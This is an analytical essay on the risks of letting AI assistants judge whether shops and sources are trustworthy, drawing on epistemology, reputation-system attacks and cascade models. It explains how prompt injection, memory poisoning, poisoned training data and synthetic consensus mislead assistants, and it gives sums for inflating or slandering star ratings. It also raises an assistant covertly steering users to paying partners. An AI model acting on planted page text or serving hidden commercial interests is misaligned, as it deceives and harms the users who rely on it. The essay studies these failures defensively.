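# Risks of Delegating Trust Judgments to AI Assistants

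## How an AI assistant comes to judge whom to trust

An AI assistant is a program, such as ChatGPT, Gemini or Perplexity, that answers questions in ordinary language and can carry out tasks on the web for its user. People sometimes ask it whether a news site is reliable, a health claim is true, or an online shop will send the goods. The answer is a trust judgment, a verdict on whether to rely on a source, claim, seller or other party. An assistant that gives such verdicts, in words or by choosing on the user's behalf, acts as an AI advisor. Laughlin's *Can you trust AI?* reports that more than half of the 4,189 UK adults whom the consumer group Which? surveyed in September 2025 use AI to search the web.

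Before AI assistants, reputation systems helped people judge whom to trust. These systems turn reports of past conduct into scores that strangers can use, such as the star ratings of sellers on a marketplace. An AI assistant may draw on such scores, or users may ask the assistant instead of looking at them. If enough users do, the assistant could become a single point of failure, a component whose error or capture makes everything that depends on it fail together. If it misjudges a shop, for example, it may give every shopper the same wrong answer, whereas their neighbours' wrong answers would have varied.

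### From question to verdict

Suppose a shopper finds a site selling Russell & Bromley shoes at a steep discount and asks an AI assistant whether the shop is genuine. Criminals have cloned the websites of Russell & Bromley and other British retailers, and AI search results have recommended the clones, according to *‘Poisoned’ AI models recommending scam websites to consumers*, a warning from the consumer-protection body National Trading Standards and the scam-checking service Ask Silver. The clones take payment for goods that never arrive.

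The assistant is built around a language model, a neural network that learned to predict text by training on an enormous body of writing. Software combines the shopper's question with instructions from the company that runs the service, and often with notes from the shopper's earlier conversations, then passes it all to the model. The model may then write a search query, and the software adds the text of the pages that come back. Some services also look up the shop's address in a database of known scams. The model writes its reply from all of this. Usually no step calculates a trust score, and the model produces "this shop looks legitimate" by the same process it would use to write a recipe.

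The assistant's judgment depends on four things: the associations with names that the model learned in training, the retrieved pages and the cues on them, any outside lists or scores, and the stored memory together with the operator's instructions. Each can help the shopper, but it can also introduce errors or let someone manipulate the result.

Training favours retailers that newspapers and forums have discussed for decades, because they leave strong associations in a model, while a shop that opened last month leaves none. This can protect people. *I Ran an AI Misinformation Experiment. Every Marketer Should See the Results*, from the search-marketing company Ahrefs, describes questioning assistants about Xarumei, a brand the company had made up. Gemini and Google's AI Mode often refused to treat the brand as real because they found no trace of it in search results or training data. Perplexity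 failed about 40% of the questions, mixing the name up with the phone maker Xiaomi. One invented brand is weak evidence for ranking the products, but the results show that an unfamiliar name can work as a warning and that a nearly familiar one can mislead. Clone shops exploit such near matches. Their operators also like to copy retailers that have closed, since the name keeps its good associations after the real site has gone.

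Retrieval fills some of the gaps in training by bringing in current pages. These carry the kinds of cues that National Trading Standards tells shoppers to look for, such as a misspelt or padded web address, prices far below the usual, clumsy text, missing company details, or no clear returns policy. A cloned site copies its wording and policies from the real shop, so most of its text will pass these checks. The remaining signs may be where the assistant does not look, such as a demand for a bank transfer that appears only at the checkout.

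Sellers know that assistants read their pages, and they can shape web content so that AI-generated answers include or favour it, a practice called generative engine optimization. Much of it is ordinary marketing, such as writing a clear product description, but a fraudster can use the same techniques to distort the evidence about a shop. In prompt injection, someone interferes with the task the shopper set by placing text in material the assistant will read, so that the assistant treats it as an instruction. This works because the model receives the user's request and the stranger's page as one stretch of text, and developers have no fully dependable way to make it obey only the request.

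It is not always clear whether an error came from training data or retrieval, as the clone shops show. National Trading Standards blames poisoned training data, meaning malicious documents that criminals plant in the text from which models learn. Yet OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, responded to the sites that Ask Silver had flagged by permanently removing them from ChatGPT's search index, the catalogue from which retrieval draws, according to ARY News' *ChatGPT shopping results hijacked by cloned retail websites*. Deleting an index entry would not change an association inside the model, so the removal suggests that the error came from retrieval. It doesn't prove this, since OpenAI had reason to delist the sites in either case. But the poisoning account has weaker support, because it rests on a general research finding that a fairly small number of documents can corrupt even a large model, and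 not on any trace of these shops in training data. The source of the error affects the remedy, because a company can delete an index entry in a day, whereas a bad association may last until the company retrains or replaces the model.

Outside lists are the easiest input to check. Ask Silver's checker, which is itself an AI tool, uses data from the Financial Conduct Authority (the UK's financial regulator), Google and its own database. An assistant with access to such a list can report that somebody has already identified an address as fraudulent, which is more reliable than guessing from the text on the page. But if the list is wrong or incomplete, the assistant's verdict can be wrong too. Fake reviews can inflate a score, and a newly cloned site won't be on any blocklist, so a clean result may only mean that nobody has complained yet.

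Shoppers are least likely to think about two of the assistant's inputs, its memory and the operator's instructions. A stored note that the user once lost money to a discount shoe site would rightly make the assistant more careful. But an attacker could get it to store a false note, which could skew its advice for months. Security researchers call this memory poisoning. The operator can influence the assistant more directly. In *AI and Trust*, Schneier (2023) calls today's online services "double agents" that work for the user and secretly for the company that owns them. He asks how anyone would know whether a chatbot recommended a hotel because it was the best deal or because the hotel paid a kickback. Schneier is warning about incentives and offers no evidence that a particular assistant does this, but the business model already exists, since search engines and marketplaces sell placement.

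### Verdicts in words and verdicts by choice

The shopper in the example asked outright and would get an explicit verdict that the site is genuine or suspicious, or that the assistant cannot tell. Most trust judgments are less visible. When someone asks where to buy the shoes, the assistant implicitly judges shops by which ones it lists or leaves out, and in what order. It judges sources in the same way when it cites them in answer to a medical question.

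The company Podqi asked ChatGPT, Gemini and Perplexity shopping questions covering some 151 brands and received 6,795 answers (Antipov, 2026, *ChatGPT, Gemini и Perplexity отправляют покупателей в поддельные магазины*). Among the answers that showed a risky shop, 57% recommended it as a place to buy, 34% showed it without comment and 9% warned against it (Landymore, 2026, *AI Chatbots Won’t Stop Recommending Scam Websites to People Trying to Shop*). The 57% covers only explicit endorsements. For a shopper who wanted to know where to buy, a bare link has much the same effect as a recommendation, and counting both raises the share to 91%.

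When an AI agent can spend money, it may act on its judgment of a deal by buying, and the user may see only a receipt, with no statement about whether the deal was trustworthy. *AI Shopping Agents Bought A Fake Deal 37% Of The Time* (Manic, 2026) describes a trial in which nine models went shopping 6,156 times and bought an obviously fake deal in 37% of cases, although one of them, Claude Opus, never did.

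Implicit verdicts are harder to contest because they come without reasons, and they can be hard to reproduce. ConsumerAffairs' *AI can recommend fake companies just as confidently as real ones* (2026) reports that when the marketing agency Fractl asked AI models the same question twice, about half of the suggested brands changed. A star rating, by contrast, is the same for everyone who looks at it on a given day. A shop that drops out of an assistant's answer may not find out, and neither may the customer who would have liked it. This instability also complicates the idea that assistants are a single point of failure, since answers that vary will not all be wrong in the same way unless they keep drawing on the same bad page.

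### Believing on another's word

A shopper who accepts an assistant's verdict has usually not seen the grounds for it. Long before AI assistants existed, philosophers studied epistemic dependence, which means believing something on another's word without being able to check the grounds oneself. Hardwig (1985), in *Epistemic Dependence*, begins with things he believes without having the evidence, such as that smoking causes lung cancer and that his car stalls because of its carburettor. He could imagine collecting the evidence for any one of these beliefs but not for all of them, because "intellect is too small and life too short".

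Hardwig argues that it can be rational to believe something on an expert's word. A layperson may have good reasons to believe that an expert has good reasons to believe a proposition. The layperson's reasons support the view that the expert has carried out the necessary inquiry. They are not evidence for the proposition itself, since the case for it is no stronger after the layperson hears of the expert than it was before. A chain of such appeals is therefore sound only if it ends with somebody who holds the evidence. Hardwig also concludes that thinking for oneself is sometimes irrational, because a person who tried it on every subject would end up with crude and untested beliefs. Checking up on an expert does not restore independence, since a patient who asks other doctors about a cardiologist is then relying on those doctors too.

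In the shoe shop example, the shopper relies on the assistant, the assistant relies on a review site, and the site relies on customers who did or did not receive their shoes. Only the customers have the evidence. The assistant is the difficult link because Hardwig's argument requires B, the shopper, to have grounds for thinking that A, the assistant, did the inquiry. An assistant may base its answer on a dozen current pages or only on a familiar-sounding name, and the two answers can read alike. Citations help if they support what the answer says.

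Hardwig says less about which expert a layperson should defer to. Goldman (2001) takes up that question in *Experts*, which imagines a novice facing two supposed experts who disagree, on a subject where the novice has no opinions worth using. Goldman lists five kinds of evidence the novice might still have: the arguments each expert gives, the agreement of other experts, appraisals by third parties (including credentials), signs of interest or bias, and track records. His conclusions are cautious but less bleak than Hardwig's picture of deference, and they apply fairly well to AI advisors.

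Arguments are a weak guide because the novice cannot assess most of the premises. The novice can observe the performance, such as how quickly and smoothly one side answers the other's points, but Goldman warns that skilled debaters and coached witnesses can fake this. Language models are fluent on every subject, including those on which they are wrong, so their fluency is almost no evidence that an answer is correct. Bailey (2025) argues in *AI 'Trustwashing' Changes How Consumers Judge Credibility* that many readers nevertheless treat fluency as a sign of truth, especially when the answer appears inside a search engine or email program they already use.

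Agreement looks more promising, and here Goldman has a small piece of probability theory. Let H be the hypothesis that the shop is genuine, and let X be a source that vouches for it. X's word should move the shopper according to the ratio

P(X vouches | H) / P(X vouches | not H).

If X vouches for 80% of genuine shops and 20% of fake ones, the ratio is 4, and a shopper who began at even odds should move to four to one. When a second source Y also vouches, the shopper multiplies by a further factor:

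P(Y vouches | X vouches, H) / P(Y vouches | X vouches, not H).

If Y has the same accuracy as X and reaches its view independently, this factor is also 4 and the odds rise to sixteen to one. If Y repeats X, both probabilities are 1, the factor is 1, and the odds stay at four to one. A source that repeats X 40% of the time, whether or not X is right, also adds nothing, because the factor is 0.4 divided by 0.4, which is 1. Goldman calls such a source a non-discriminating reflector and gives the examples of a guru's followers and people passing on a rumour.

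Much of the trouble with AI advisors comes from that second factor. Ten pages praising a shop are worth ten opinions only if ten parties formed them separately, and a model reading the pages has little evidence of whether they did. Asking a second assistant may not help much if it retrieves the same pages. Coady argues in *When experts disagree* that Goldman's principle about non-independent opinions is not true in general and that Goldman's formal argument relies on an illegitimate assumption, but agrees that simply counting opinions is often a bad idea. Even so, it is hard to deny that a pure copy of an opinion adds no evidence, and such copies are easy to make on the web.

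When an AI advisor rates a shop or a news site, it acts as a third-party appraiser, or what Goldman calls a "meta-expert". The user then needs some reason to trust the advisor. An appraiser's interests matter, and they are among the easier things for a novice to find out about. Goldman cites a study of published research on new cancer drugs in which 38% of the reports with nonprofit sponsors reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those with drug-company sponsors.

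Goldman thinks track records may be the best evidence of all, because a claim that only an expert can assess today may be plain to everyone later. A layperson can't check a forecast of an eclipse in 2130 now, but anyone in the right place on the day will be able to. An assistant's judgments of shops can be checked this way, because buyers find out whether their parcels arrive. Its judgments of news sources mostly can't be, and readers may go for years without learning that they trusted the wrong one. Companies also keep replacing the models inside assistants, so an assistant's good record may belong to a model it no longer uses.

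Some doubt that the novice's problem has a solution. *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem*, a 2024 reply, accepts Goldman's reasons why novices should not settle the disputed issue themselves, but recommends abandoning the problem as he framed it. If that is right, people who cannot rank experts cannot be expected to rank AI advisors by the same means, and more of the burden falls on whoever builds and oversees those advisors.

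### When trust in an assistant is justified

*Should Users Trust Advanced AI Assistants?* (Manzini, Keeling and colleagues, 2024) is a philosophical paper about assistants in particular, written by researchers at Google and Google DeepMind, whose company makes such products. It distinguishes trust from reliance. Relying on something means predicting its behaviour from its past, while trusting someone also involves expectations about their motives and commitments. Some philosophers therefore hold that trusting a machine is a category error, because machines have no motives. Manzini and colleagues reply that people can trust an assistant indirectly, by trusting those who built it, and that these systems are too opaque and unpredictable for reliance in the strict sense.

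Manzini and colleagues set two conditions for trust, competence and alignment, and apply both to the assistant and to its developer. The assistant must be able to do its job and be aligned with the user's values and interests. The developer must have the skill to build a capable assistant, and the skill, motives and commitments to build an aligned one. Meeting one condition does not make up for failing the other. An assistant fails on competence if it serves the shopper faithfully but cannot spot a cloned shoe shop, and on alignment if it could spot the clone but steers the shopper to a paying partner instead. Manzini and colleagues give the example of a user who thinks of the assistant as a trusted friend booking holidays to suit them, when it is designed in a way that makes it more likely to book with companies that have paid for access. The user may not notice either kind of failure, because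 a mistaken recommendation and a paid one can look the same on the screen.

Manzini and colleagues distinguish trust that is well placed because the assistant is trustworthy from trust that is reasonable given the user's evidence. Users can act only on the second kind, which may turn out to be misplaced. Manzini and colleagues call for evidence about the assistant's design, the developer's practices and outside governance, which they treat as a sign of trustworthiness but not proof. Similarly, hospital patients seldom know a surgeon's motives but trust the licensing, regulations and professional norms. Schneier wants comparable backing for AI, including legal duties like those that require doctors and lawyers to act in their clients' interests, and does not expect the market to supply it. Ordinary users today have little such evidence or backing to rely on when an assistant tells them whether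 to trust a shoe shop.

There is still a strong case for asking the assistant. Nobody can inspect every seller, and the alternatives are mostly other forms of delegation. AARP, the American organisation for older people, advises anyone checking a retailer by hand to search for the retailer's name with words like "scam" or "complaint" and to consult a tracker that collects fraud reports. Both steps rely on somebody else's index or list. AARP also cautions that scammers manipulate search results and pay to appear at the top of them, so the page of links that people used before AI answers was not neutral either. An assistant that reads the company details, the returns policy and twenty complaints in a few seconds may do more checking than a tired person on a phone would. Refusing its help can also do harm, and Manzini and colleagues point out that unwarranted distrust could most hurt groups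 that technology has already served badly.

Bailey still sees a loss in the change. A page of links makes searchers open several sources and compare them, while a single synthesized answer hides the sources' disagreements and encourages people to stop there. Her essay does not measure how many searchers did compare sources.

The fair comparison for AI advisors is thus with the search results, star ratings, badges and friends that people would otherwise have used, not with a perfectly informed shopper. Whether an AI advisor is more trustworthy than those sources, less trustworthy or merely different depends partly on whether its users are led to fraudulent shops or false claims more often than other people, and whether it costs a manipulator more or less to fool the assistant than the older systems. It also depends on how many people the assistant misleads when it is wrong, and how long its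 errors go unnoticed.

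## Theory: how ratings are gamed and what changes when everyone uses one rater

How hard it is to fool a reputation system depends heavily on how hard it is to get a new identity. A small-town shopkeeper who cheats customers is still recognizable afterward, but an online seller can close one account and open another in minutes. Economists and computer scientists worked out many of the consequences in the early 2000s, long before people asked chatbots about shops. Their results still matter because AI assistants read the reviews and web pages that manipulators produce.

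### Shedding a bad name

*The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms* (Friedman and Resnick, 2001) models an online community as a repeated game. Each round pairs players at random, and each player either cooperates or cheats. Two cooperators get 1 point each, two cheaters get 0, and when a cheater meets a cooperator, the cheater gets 2 and the cooperator gets −1. Some players leave after every round and newcomers replace them. Everyone can see the full history of every name, but nobody can tell whether a new name belongs to a new person.

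If names are permanent, a simple rule keeps almost everyone honest: cheat anyone who broke the rule in the last round, and cooperate with everybody else. The rule fails when players can change names freely, because a player can cheat, take a new name and be treated as a newcomer, with whom others cooperate. The community could instead threaten to stop cooperating altogether after a single offence. That would work if nobody made mistakes, but one mistake or one malicious player would end all cooperation permanently.

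A sturdier convention makes newcomers "pay their dues". Established players cheat them some of the time and the newcomers put up with it, so a fresh start costs something and members with a good record prefer to keep it. If a fraction d of the players leaves each round, the average payoff per round is

1 − d/(2 − d),

compared with 1 under permanent names. When a tenth of the players leave each round, this comes to about 0.95, a loss of roughly 5%. Friedman and Resnick prove that in a large population with occasional mistakes no other equilibrium does appreciably better. Some distrust of newcomers is therefore an unavoidable cost of cheap names, and honest newcomers pay for it.

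An entry fee could replace the dues, but a fee high enough to deter a rich cheat will also keep out poor honest players. Paid marks of trust have a related weakness, adverse selection, in which the least trustworthy parties are the most eager to buy them. Friedman and Resnick prefer to have an intermediary issue each person a single pseudonym per community. The intermediary can use cryptography to sign the pseudonym without seeing it, much as someone can sign a document inside a sealed envelope lined with carbon paper, so it knows who has a pseudonym but not which one.

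An assistant that treats an unfamiliar shop as suspect, as Gemini did with the brand Ahrefs made up, imposes dues of this kind. An honest new shop loses some sales, but a fraudster who planned to open a new shop every month loses more. The clone shops avoid these dues by stealing an established name, which no player in the model can do.

### One actor posing as many

Friedman and Resnick assume that the public history is accurate. Real reputation systems rely on reports from users, and anyone who can open one new account can usually open many. In a Sybil attack, one actor poses as many independent participants to sway a system that counts their reports or votes. *The Sybil Attack*, a 2002 paper by Douceur on peer-to-peer networks, introduced the term. In these networks, ordinary computers do work for one another and may store copies of a file on several machines in case one is hostile. The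 copies give no protection if those machines are actually a single machine using several identities.

Douceur asks how a computer could tell strangers apart if no central authority vouched for them. It could set each one a puzzle that takes a lot of computing power to solve in time. But the weakest honest machine has to be able to solve it, so an attacker with a thousand times that machine's power can pose as a thousand machines. If the computer tests the strangers one after another, even an ordinary machine can pose as any number of machines, because it reuses its capacity for each test.

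The computer could also accept newcomers that existing members vouch for. If five vouchers are enough, an attacker with five accepted false identities can use them to vouch for unlimited others. Timing can also be exploited. If 100 honest members run their tests at different times, even the weakest attacker can show a different name to each group of five and end up with 20 accepted identities. Douceur concludes that Sybil attacks are always possible without a central authority, except under unrealistic assumptions about resources and coordination.

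He also warns about systems that rely, with little acknowledgment, on an outside safeguard. His example is a storage network that identified machines partly by their internet addresses. It would lose its protection if a planned change made addresses easier to multiply. Online reviews had a similar informal safeguard. Writing fifty different articles in praise of a shop used to take many hours or many writers, so the articles were some evidence that a number of people liked it. A language model can now write all fifty in minutes. An assistant that still counts agreement among pages as support can be misled by synthetic consensus, in which one actor controls several pages that look like independent sources in agreement.

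A better scoring formula will not fully solve this. Cheng and Friedman proved in 2005 that Sybil attacks can defeat any symmetric reputation system, which Traupman defines as one whose scores stay the same when the participants' labels change. In such a system, a score depends only on the pattern of who trusts whom. In a marketplace of a thousand accounts, a low-ranked fraudster could create a thousand fake accounts that trust one another in exactly the same pattern as the real ones. The fake copy of a high-ranked seller would then get the same score as the original. Loiseau (2016) notes in the lecture slides *Network Economics* that no symmetric system can fully protect its rankings even if the attacker may add only one extra account. PageRank, the link-based method behind Google's original search engine, is symmetric and so has the same weakness.

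Asymmetric systems can do better because they measure trust from the point of view of whoever is asking. One method treats trust as water flowing from the asker through pipes, which are wider for more trusted links, and scores a seller by how much water can reach it. However many fake accounts a fraudster creates, water reaches them only through links that real people have made. Loiseau's slides list this max-flow method as safe against attackers trying to raise their own score, but not against those trying to improve their rank, which they can also do by lowering someone else's score. PathRank, a simpler method that uses only the best single route from the asker to the seller, resists both.

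AI advisors mostly start from the same open web for everyone, which puts them closer to the symmetric case. An assistant could instead start from sources the user already trusts, or from a regulator's register, and work outwards. It could then offer little help with shops unconnected to those sources, and an attacker would gain more from memory poisoning, because a false entry among the trusted sources would affect everything reached through it.

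*Provably manipulation-resistant reputation systems* (Christiano, 2016) proposes a system with a strong mathematical guarantee even under very pessimistic assumptions. Christiano says many reputation systems instead rely on secret algorithms, low stakes or side information to spot malicious users, and he compares this to cryptography before it had a formal theory of security. AI advisors are in much the same position, and an agent that can spend its user's money lacks the protection of low stakes.

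### Raising, lowering and resetting a score

*A Survey of Attack and Defense Techniques for Reputation Systems* (Hoffman, Zage and Nita-Rotaru, 2009) sorts attacks by the attacker's goal. In self-promotion, attackers inflate their own reputation. In slander, they lower someone else's with false complaints. In whitewashing, they shed a bad record, often by returning under a new name. Attackers can also combine these methods in an orchestrated attack, or overload the system so that nobody can get a score.

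A star rating shows how much self-promotion costs. Suppose a shop has n honest ratings with an average of r, and its owner wants to reach a target average t on a five-star scale. After adding m false five-star ratings, the average is (nr + 5m)/(n + m). Setting this equal to t and solving for m gives

m = n(t − r)/(5 − t).

A shop with 40 honest ratings averaging 3.2 needs 40 × 1.3/0.5 = 104 false five-star ratings to reach 4.5. It would need 32 to reach 4.0 and 320 to reach 4.8, because each false rating raises the average less as the average gets closer to five. A shop with 4,000 honest ratings and the same average would need a hundred times as many in each case.

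Slander takes far fewer false ratings when the target is a good shop. Lowering the average of a shop with n ratings from r to t takes n(r − t)/(t − 1) one-star ratings, so a rival can push a shop with 40 ratings from 4.5 to just under 4.0 with seven. The shop then needs 49 new five-star ratings to get back to 4.5. Whitewashing can also take few false ratings. The owner of the 3.2 shop could abandon the account, open another and post ten false ratings there for a perfect average, although shoppers may distrust a shop with so few reviews.

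These sums assume that every rating counts equally in the average. A marketplace can raise the cost by accepting ratings only from buyers, since each false rating then requires a purchase. If the marketplace keeps, say, £2 of each sale, an owner who buys from their own shop through fake accounts pays £208 in commission for the 104 ratings. Hoffman and colleagues note that colluding accounts can defeat proof-of-transaction rules this way, by making real transactions with one another. Investigators can look for groups of accounts that deal almost exclusively among themselves, but finding such groups reliably is computationally hard, and careful attackers mix in honest transactions.

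Most defences against one attack make another easier. A system that ignores complaints is immune to slander, but it also prevents honest customers from warning others. One that reacts strongly to complaints catches cheats quickly but also punishes victims of slander. Giving weight to a long history makes new accounts less useful to fraudsters, but it lets a seller build a good name over several years and then cheat for weeks before the score reflects it. Hoffman and colleagues also describe teams of attackers who take turns cheating while the others behave well to rebuild their reputations.

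Even without an attacker, a score may be wrong because customers don't bother to give honest feedback. Friedman, Resnick and Sami (2011) place this problem alongside whitewashing and Sybil attacks. Paying reviewers for agreeing with one another makes it worse, since the one unhappy customer of a well-liked seller would do better to keep quiet (Loiseau's slides). Peer prediction pays reviewers according to how well their report predicts another reviewer's report, given the system's prior estimates. Honest reporting is then an equilibrium, but so is everyone always reporting that the product is good.

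The 104 has no equivalent for an assistant that reads some web pages and writes a verdict. Its model does not average the pages by a fixed rule, so one well-placed page might be enough to change the verdict, or a hundred might fail. Only experiments can show how much false evidence it takes.

A central body can check identities, which makes Sybil attacks harder. Hoffman and colleagues say that a central authority can better protect the scores it publishes but is also "a single point of weakness". The operator of a widely used AI advisor can likewise employ fraud specialists and maintain scam databases, which no shopper could do.

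### When everyone gets the same verdict

Sharing an advisor can also affect how much people in a crowd learn from one another. In an information cascade, people follow earlier verdicts, so their own verdicts stop reflecting their own evidence. *One AI Signal, Many Human Judgments* (Lu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) adds an AI to the standard mathematical model of such cascades. The setting is a social media platform that labels news stories as probably true or probably false.

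In the model a story is equally likely to be true or false, and users judge it one after another. Each user has a private impression that is right with probability q. Each also sees the AI's verdict, which is right with probability α and is the same for everybody, and the public verdicts of earlier users. Nobody sees anyone else's private impression. Users combine all this by Bayes' rule, which is simplest in log-odds, where independent pieces of evidence add up. A source that is right with probability p contributes ln(p/(1 − p)), with a plus sign if it points to true and a minus sign if it points to false. One AI verdict is therefore worth

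k* = ln(α/(1 − α)) / ln(q/(1 − q))

private impressions. If k* is at least 1, the AI's verdict outweighs any one person's impression.

If q = 0.65 and α = 0.80, the AI's verdict contributes 1.39 and a private impression 0.62, so k* is about 2.2. Suppose the AI labels a story true and the first user privately thinks it is false. The total is 1.39 − 0.62 = 0.77, which is positive, so the user posts "true". The second user knows that the first would have posted "true" in any case, so they learn nothing from the post. That leaves them in the same position as the first user, and they also follow the AI, as does everyone after them. The whole crowd is wrong whenever the AI is wrong, which is 20% of the time. If 101 people with the same 65% accuracy judged the story separately and took a majority vote, they would be wrong only about 0.1% of the time.

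Social media users seldom judge separately, though, and when they see one another's verdicts they also form cascades without any AI. In the version of the model without AI, the second user has one public verdict and one private impression of equal strength, and the model's rule is that the public verdict wins when the two conflict. Everyone ends up copying the first user, who is wrong 35% of the time, so an AI that is wrong 20% of the time is an improvement.

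Users can still correct an AI that is slightly less accurate than they are. With α = 0.64, its verdict is worth 0.58, just less than one private impression. If the first user agrees with the AI, their combined evidence starts a cascade. If the first user disagrees, the verdict and the impression nearly cancel out, and the next user's impression also counts. The model's formulas give the following results for people who are right 65% of the time.

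| What people see before judging | How often the crowd settles on the wrong verdict |
|---|---|
| Nothing, and 101 of them take a majority vote | about 0.1% |
| Earlier verdicts, no AI | 35% |
| Earlier verdicts and an AI that is right 64% of the time | 26% |
| Earlier verdicts and an AI that is right 66% of the time | 34% |
| Earlier verdicts and an AI that is right 80% of the time | 20% |

Improving the AI's accuracy from 64% to 66% makes the crowd worse, because people stop adding what they know. Lu and colleagues describe this as a trade-off between preserving the AI's correct verdicts and correcting its wrong ones. A crowd that defers to the AI preserves every correct verdict but corrects no wrong ones, while a crowd that treats it as a weak hint preserves 84% of the correct verdicts and corrects 55% of the wrong ones, at q = 0.65. Deferring is better only when the AI is right more than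 about 78% of the time, or about 87% if spreading a falsehood does twice as much harm as missing a truth.

When people defer to the same AI, their agreement can badly mislead an outsider. Someone who saw 101 people call a story true, and assumed they had judged it independently, would calculate odds of more than a billion billion billion to one in its favour. The correct odds are four to one, because the AI's verdict is the only evidence. The users are what Goldman calls non-discriminating reflectors, since they repeat the AI's verdict whether or not it is right.

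### How people weigh the AI in practice

Lu and colleagues fitted their model to data from an earlier experiment in which people judged 40 news stories. The experiment had 480 sequences of 11 participants each. Participants recorded a first impression, looked at the earlier verdicts and then gave a final verdict. A third of the sequences had no AI. In another third, participants saw the AI's verdict before forming their own impression, and in the rest they saw it afterwards.

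The AI was right about 75% of the stories, while people's first impressions were right about 51.5% of the time. Perfect Bayesian users would have given one AI verdict as much weight as about 18 private impressions and followed it every time, but the first real participant in each group agreed with the AI about 65% of the time. All 11 participants agreed with it in only 4% of the groups that saw the AI first and 12% of those that saw it later.

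On average, participants gave the AI's verdict about as much weight as the verdicts of 3.5 earlier participants when they saw it after forming their own impression, and about as much as those of 6 earlier participants when they saw it before. They still gave it only about half the weight of their own impression. But about 20% of participants belonged to a group that gave the AI's verdict at least as much weight as their own impressions, which is enough to start a cascade, while 46% relied much more on their own impressions. The model could not clearly classify the rest.

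The AI did pull groups towards its mistakes. When it was wrong, the majority reached the right answer in 33% of groups that saw it first and 38% of those that saw it later, compared with about 54% of groups without AI. When it was right, the majority was right in 71% of both kinds of group. The AI was right on three stories in four, so majorities with its help were right about 62% of the time overall. That was more often than majorities without it, but less often than if they had copied it. In this experiment, people lost more accuracy by trusting the AI too little than by trusting it too much. That may not hold when people know more than they do about unfamiliar headlines, such as when they judge whether a shop they have used before is reliable.

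One experiment with one set of stories is a narrow basis for numbers like these. Some of the results do not fit the model. About a third of the groups settled on a verdict against the AI, whether or not the AI was right, and this happened much more often for some stories than for others. This suggests that people share misleading impressions of particular stories, whereas the model treats their errors as independent. If so, a majority vote of real people would be wrong more often than the 0.1% in the table.

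Lu and colleagues also simulated a remedy in which different users receive different AI verdicts. Each simulated crowd had 60 people who were individually right 70% of the time; 40% of them gave the AI too much weight and the rest too little. With an AI that was right 85% of the time, giving each person a separate verdict raised the crowd's accuracy from 85% to 99%. With an AI that was right 60% of the time, accuracy rose from 77% to 88%. Calling in an expert whenever a crowd was slow to agree helped less, because people who trusted the AI too much made the crowd agree quickly. With the stronger AI, the expert was called in for only 13% of cases.

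The remedy works because the simulated verdicts are independent, so one user's AI can be right when another's is wrong. Different assistants may not be independent, since companies train their models on much of the same text. Tests of how much models agree provide direct evidence of how much variety different assistants offer.

Assistants also differ from the AI in the model because most people consult them in private and so don't see other users' verdicts. People can then all make the same mistake without a cascade if each gives the assistant more weight than their own impression. If they give it less weight, they follow their own judgment and their errors stay varied, but nobody benefits from anyone else's knowledge. Some private verdicts become public later. A shopper who followed an assistant's advice may post a review or link to the shop, and the assistant may then retrieve that page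 and treat it as new support for its own recommendation. This loop cannot arise in the model because the AI gives its verdict once and never learns from the crowd.

### Many choosers, one algorithm

An algorithm can be more accurate than any of the people it replaces and still lead to worse decisions when everyone uses it. *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2021) proves this for a simple hiring market. The term "monoculture" comes from farming, where a single disease can destroy a field planted with one crop, but the paper's result holds even without a comparable shock.

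Suppose two firms each want to hire one person from the same pool. Each can rank the candidates with its own human recruiter or with a shared algorithm that is more accurate than either recruiter. The firms hire in random order, and each takes the highest-ranked candidate still available. If both use the algorithm, they share one ranking, including its errors, so the second firm gets the algorithm's second choice. If each uses its own recruiter, the second firm's first choice may still be available, and that person is often better than the second name on a shared list.

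The theorem has two conditions. First, when two equally accurate, independent rankings disagree about the best candidate, the first name on either list must on average be better than the second. Second, the firm that hires second must be better off when its rival uses a less accurate ranking, since the rival is then less likely to have taken the best person. Under these conditions, for any level of human accuracy there is a more accurate algorithm that each firm will prefer to human recruiters whatever the other firm does, even though both would do better on average if they both used human recruiters.

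The proof considers a firm whose rival uses an algorithm to rank candidates. If the algorithm is exactly as accurate as a recruiter, the firm prefers its own independent ranking. If the algorithm is nearly perfect, the firm prefers to use it too. At some level of accuracy in between, the firm has no preference. Using the algorithm gives it no advantage at that point, but the algorithm makes its rival a stronger competitor, so the two firms together do worse than if neither had it. If the algorithm is slightly more accurate than that, both firms choose to use it and still end up worse off. This harm occurs only within a range of accuracy, and a sufficiently accurate algorithm is better for everyone.

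*Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) derives a tight bound on the welfare loss in a related hiring market with shared advice and concludes that monoculture does not seem to pose a grave risk to overall welfare there. It leaves the size of the loss in Kleinberg and Raghavan's own model as an open problem.

Raghavan has since co-written a partial defence of monoculture, *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (Hedden and Raghavan, 2026). It addresses the common fear that a person rejected by a shared algorithm will be shut out everywhere. Hedden and Raghavan reply that if the number of jobs is fixed, the same number of people will be unemployed however firms choose. With three candidates, two jobs and random rankings, a given candidate misses out in 2 of the 6 possible shared rankings and in 12 of the 36 possible pairs of separate rankings, which is a third of the time in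 both cases. They also find that concerns about gaming can count for or against a shared algorithm. They give more weight to the objection that one algorithm wastes information, because it loses the wisdom of crowds and favours familiar types of candidate over less certain ones who might turn out better. Combining many algorithms into one could recover that information, but they are unsure whether it is practical.

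The hiring models fit trust judgments only in part. Two shoppers can buy from the same good shop, so one shopper's choice usually doesn't leave the other with second best. Kleinberg and Raghavan's result fits plumbers or builders better, because they can take only so many jobs. The reply about exclusion is also weaker for shops than for job applicants, because there is no fixed number of shops that must be judged trustworthy, and one large retailer can often serve all the customers that a rejected shop loses. Hedden and Raghavan accept that separate algorithms would give a person more chances if each firm hired anyone above a fixed score, but they point out that this assumes extra jobs. For shops the assumption is reasonable, because an advisor can approve as many as deserve it. An honest shop that a dominant advisor wrongly distrusts may therefore have nowhere else to find customers.

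### When corrupting an advisor pays

So far the shared rater has made honest mistakes. An attacker creates them on purpose, and an attack for profit is worth making when

cost < (users asking) × (advisor's share) × (chance of being fooled) × (gain per victim).

A user's chance of being fooled has two parts. One is the attack success rate, the share of cases in which the assistant passes on the attacker's planted claim as its own recommendation. The other is the share of users who then act on that recommendation.

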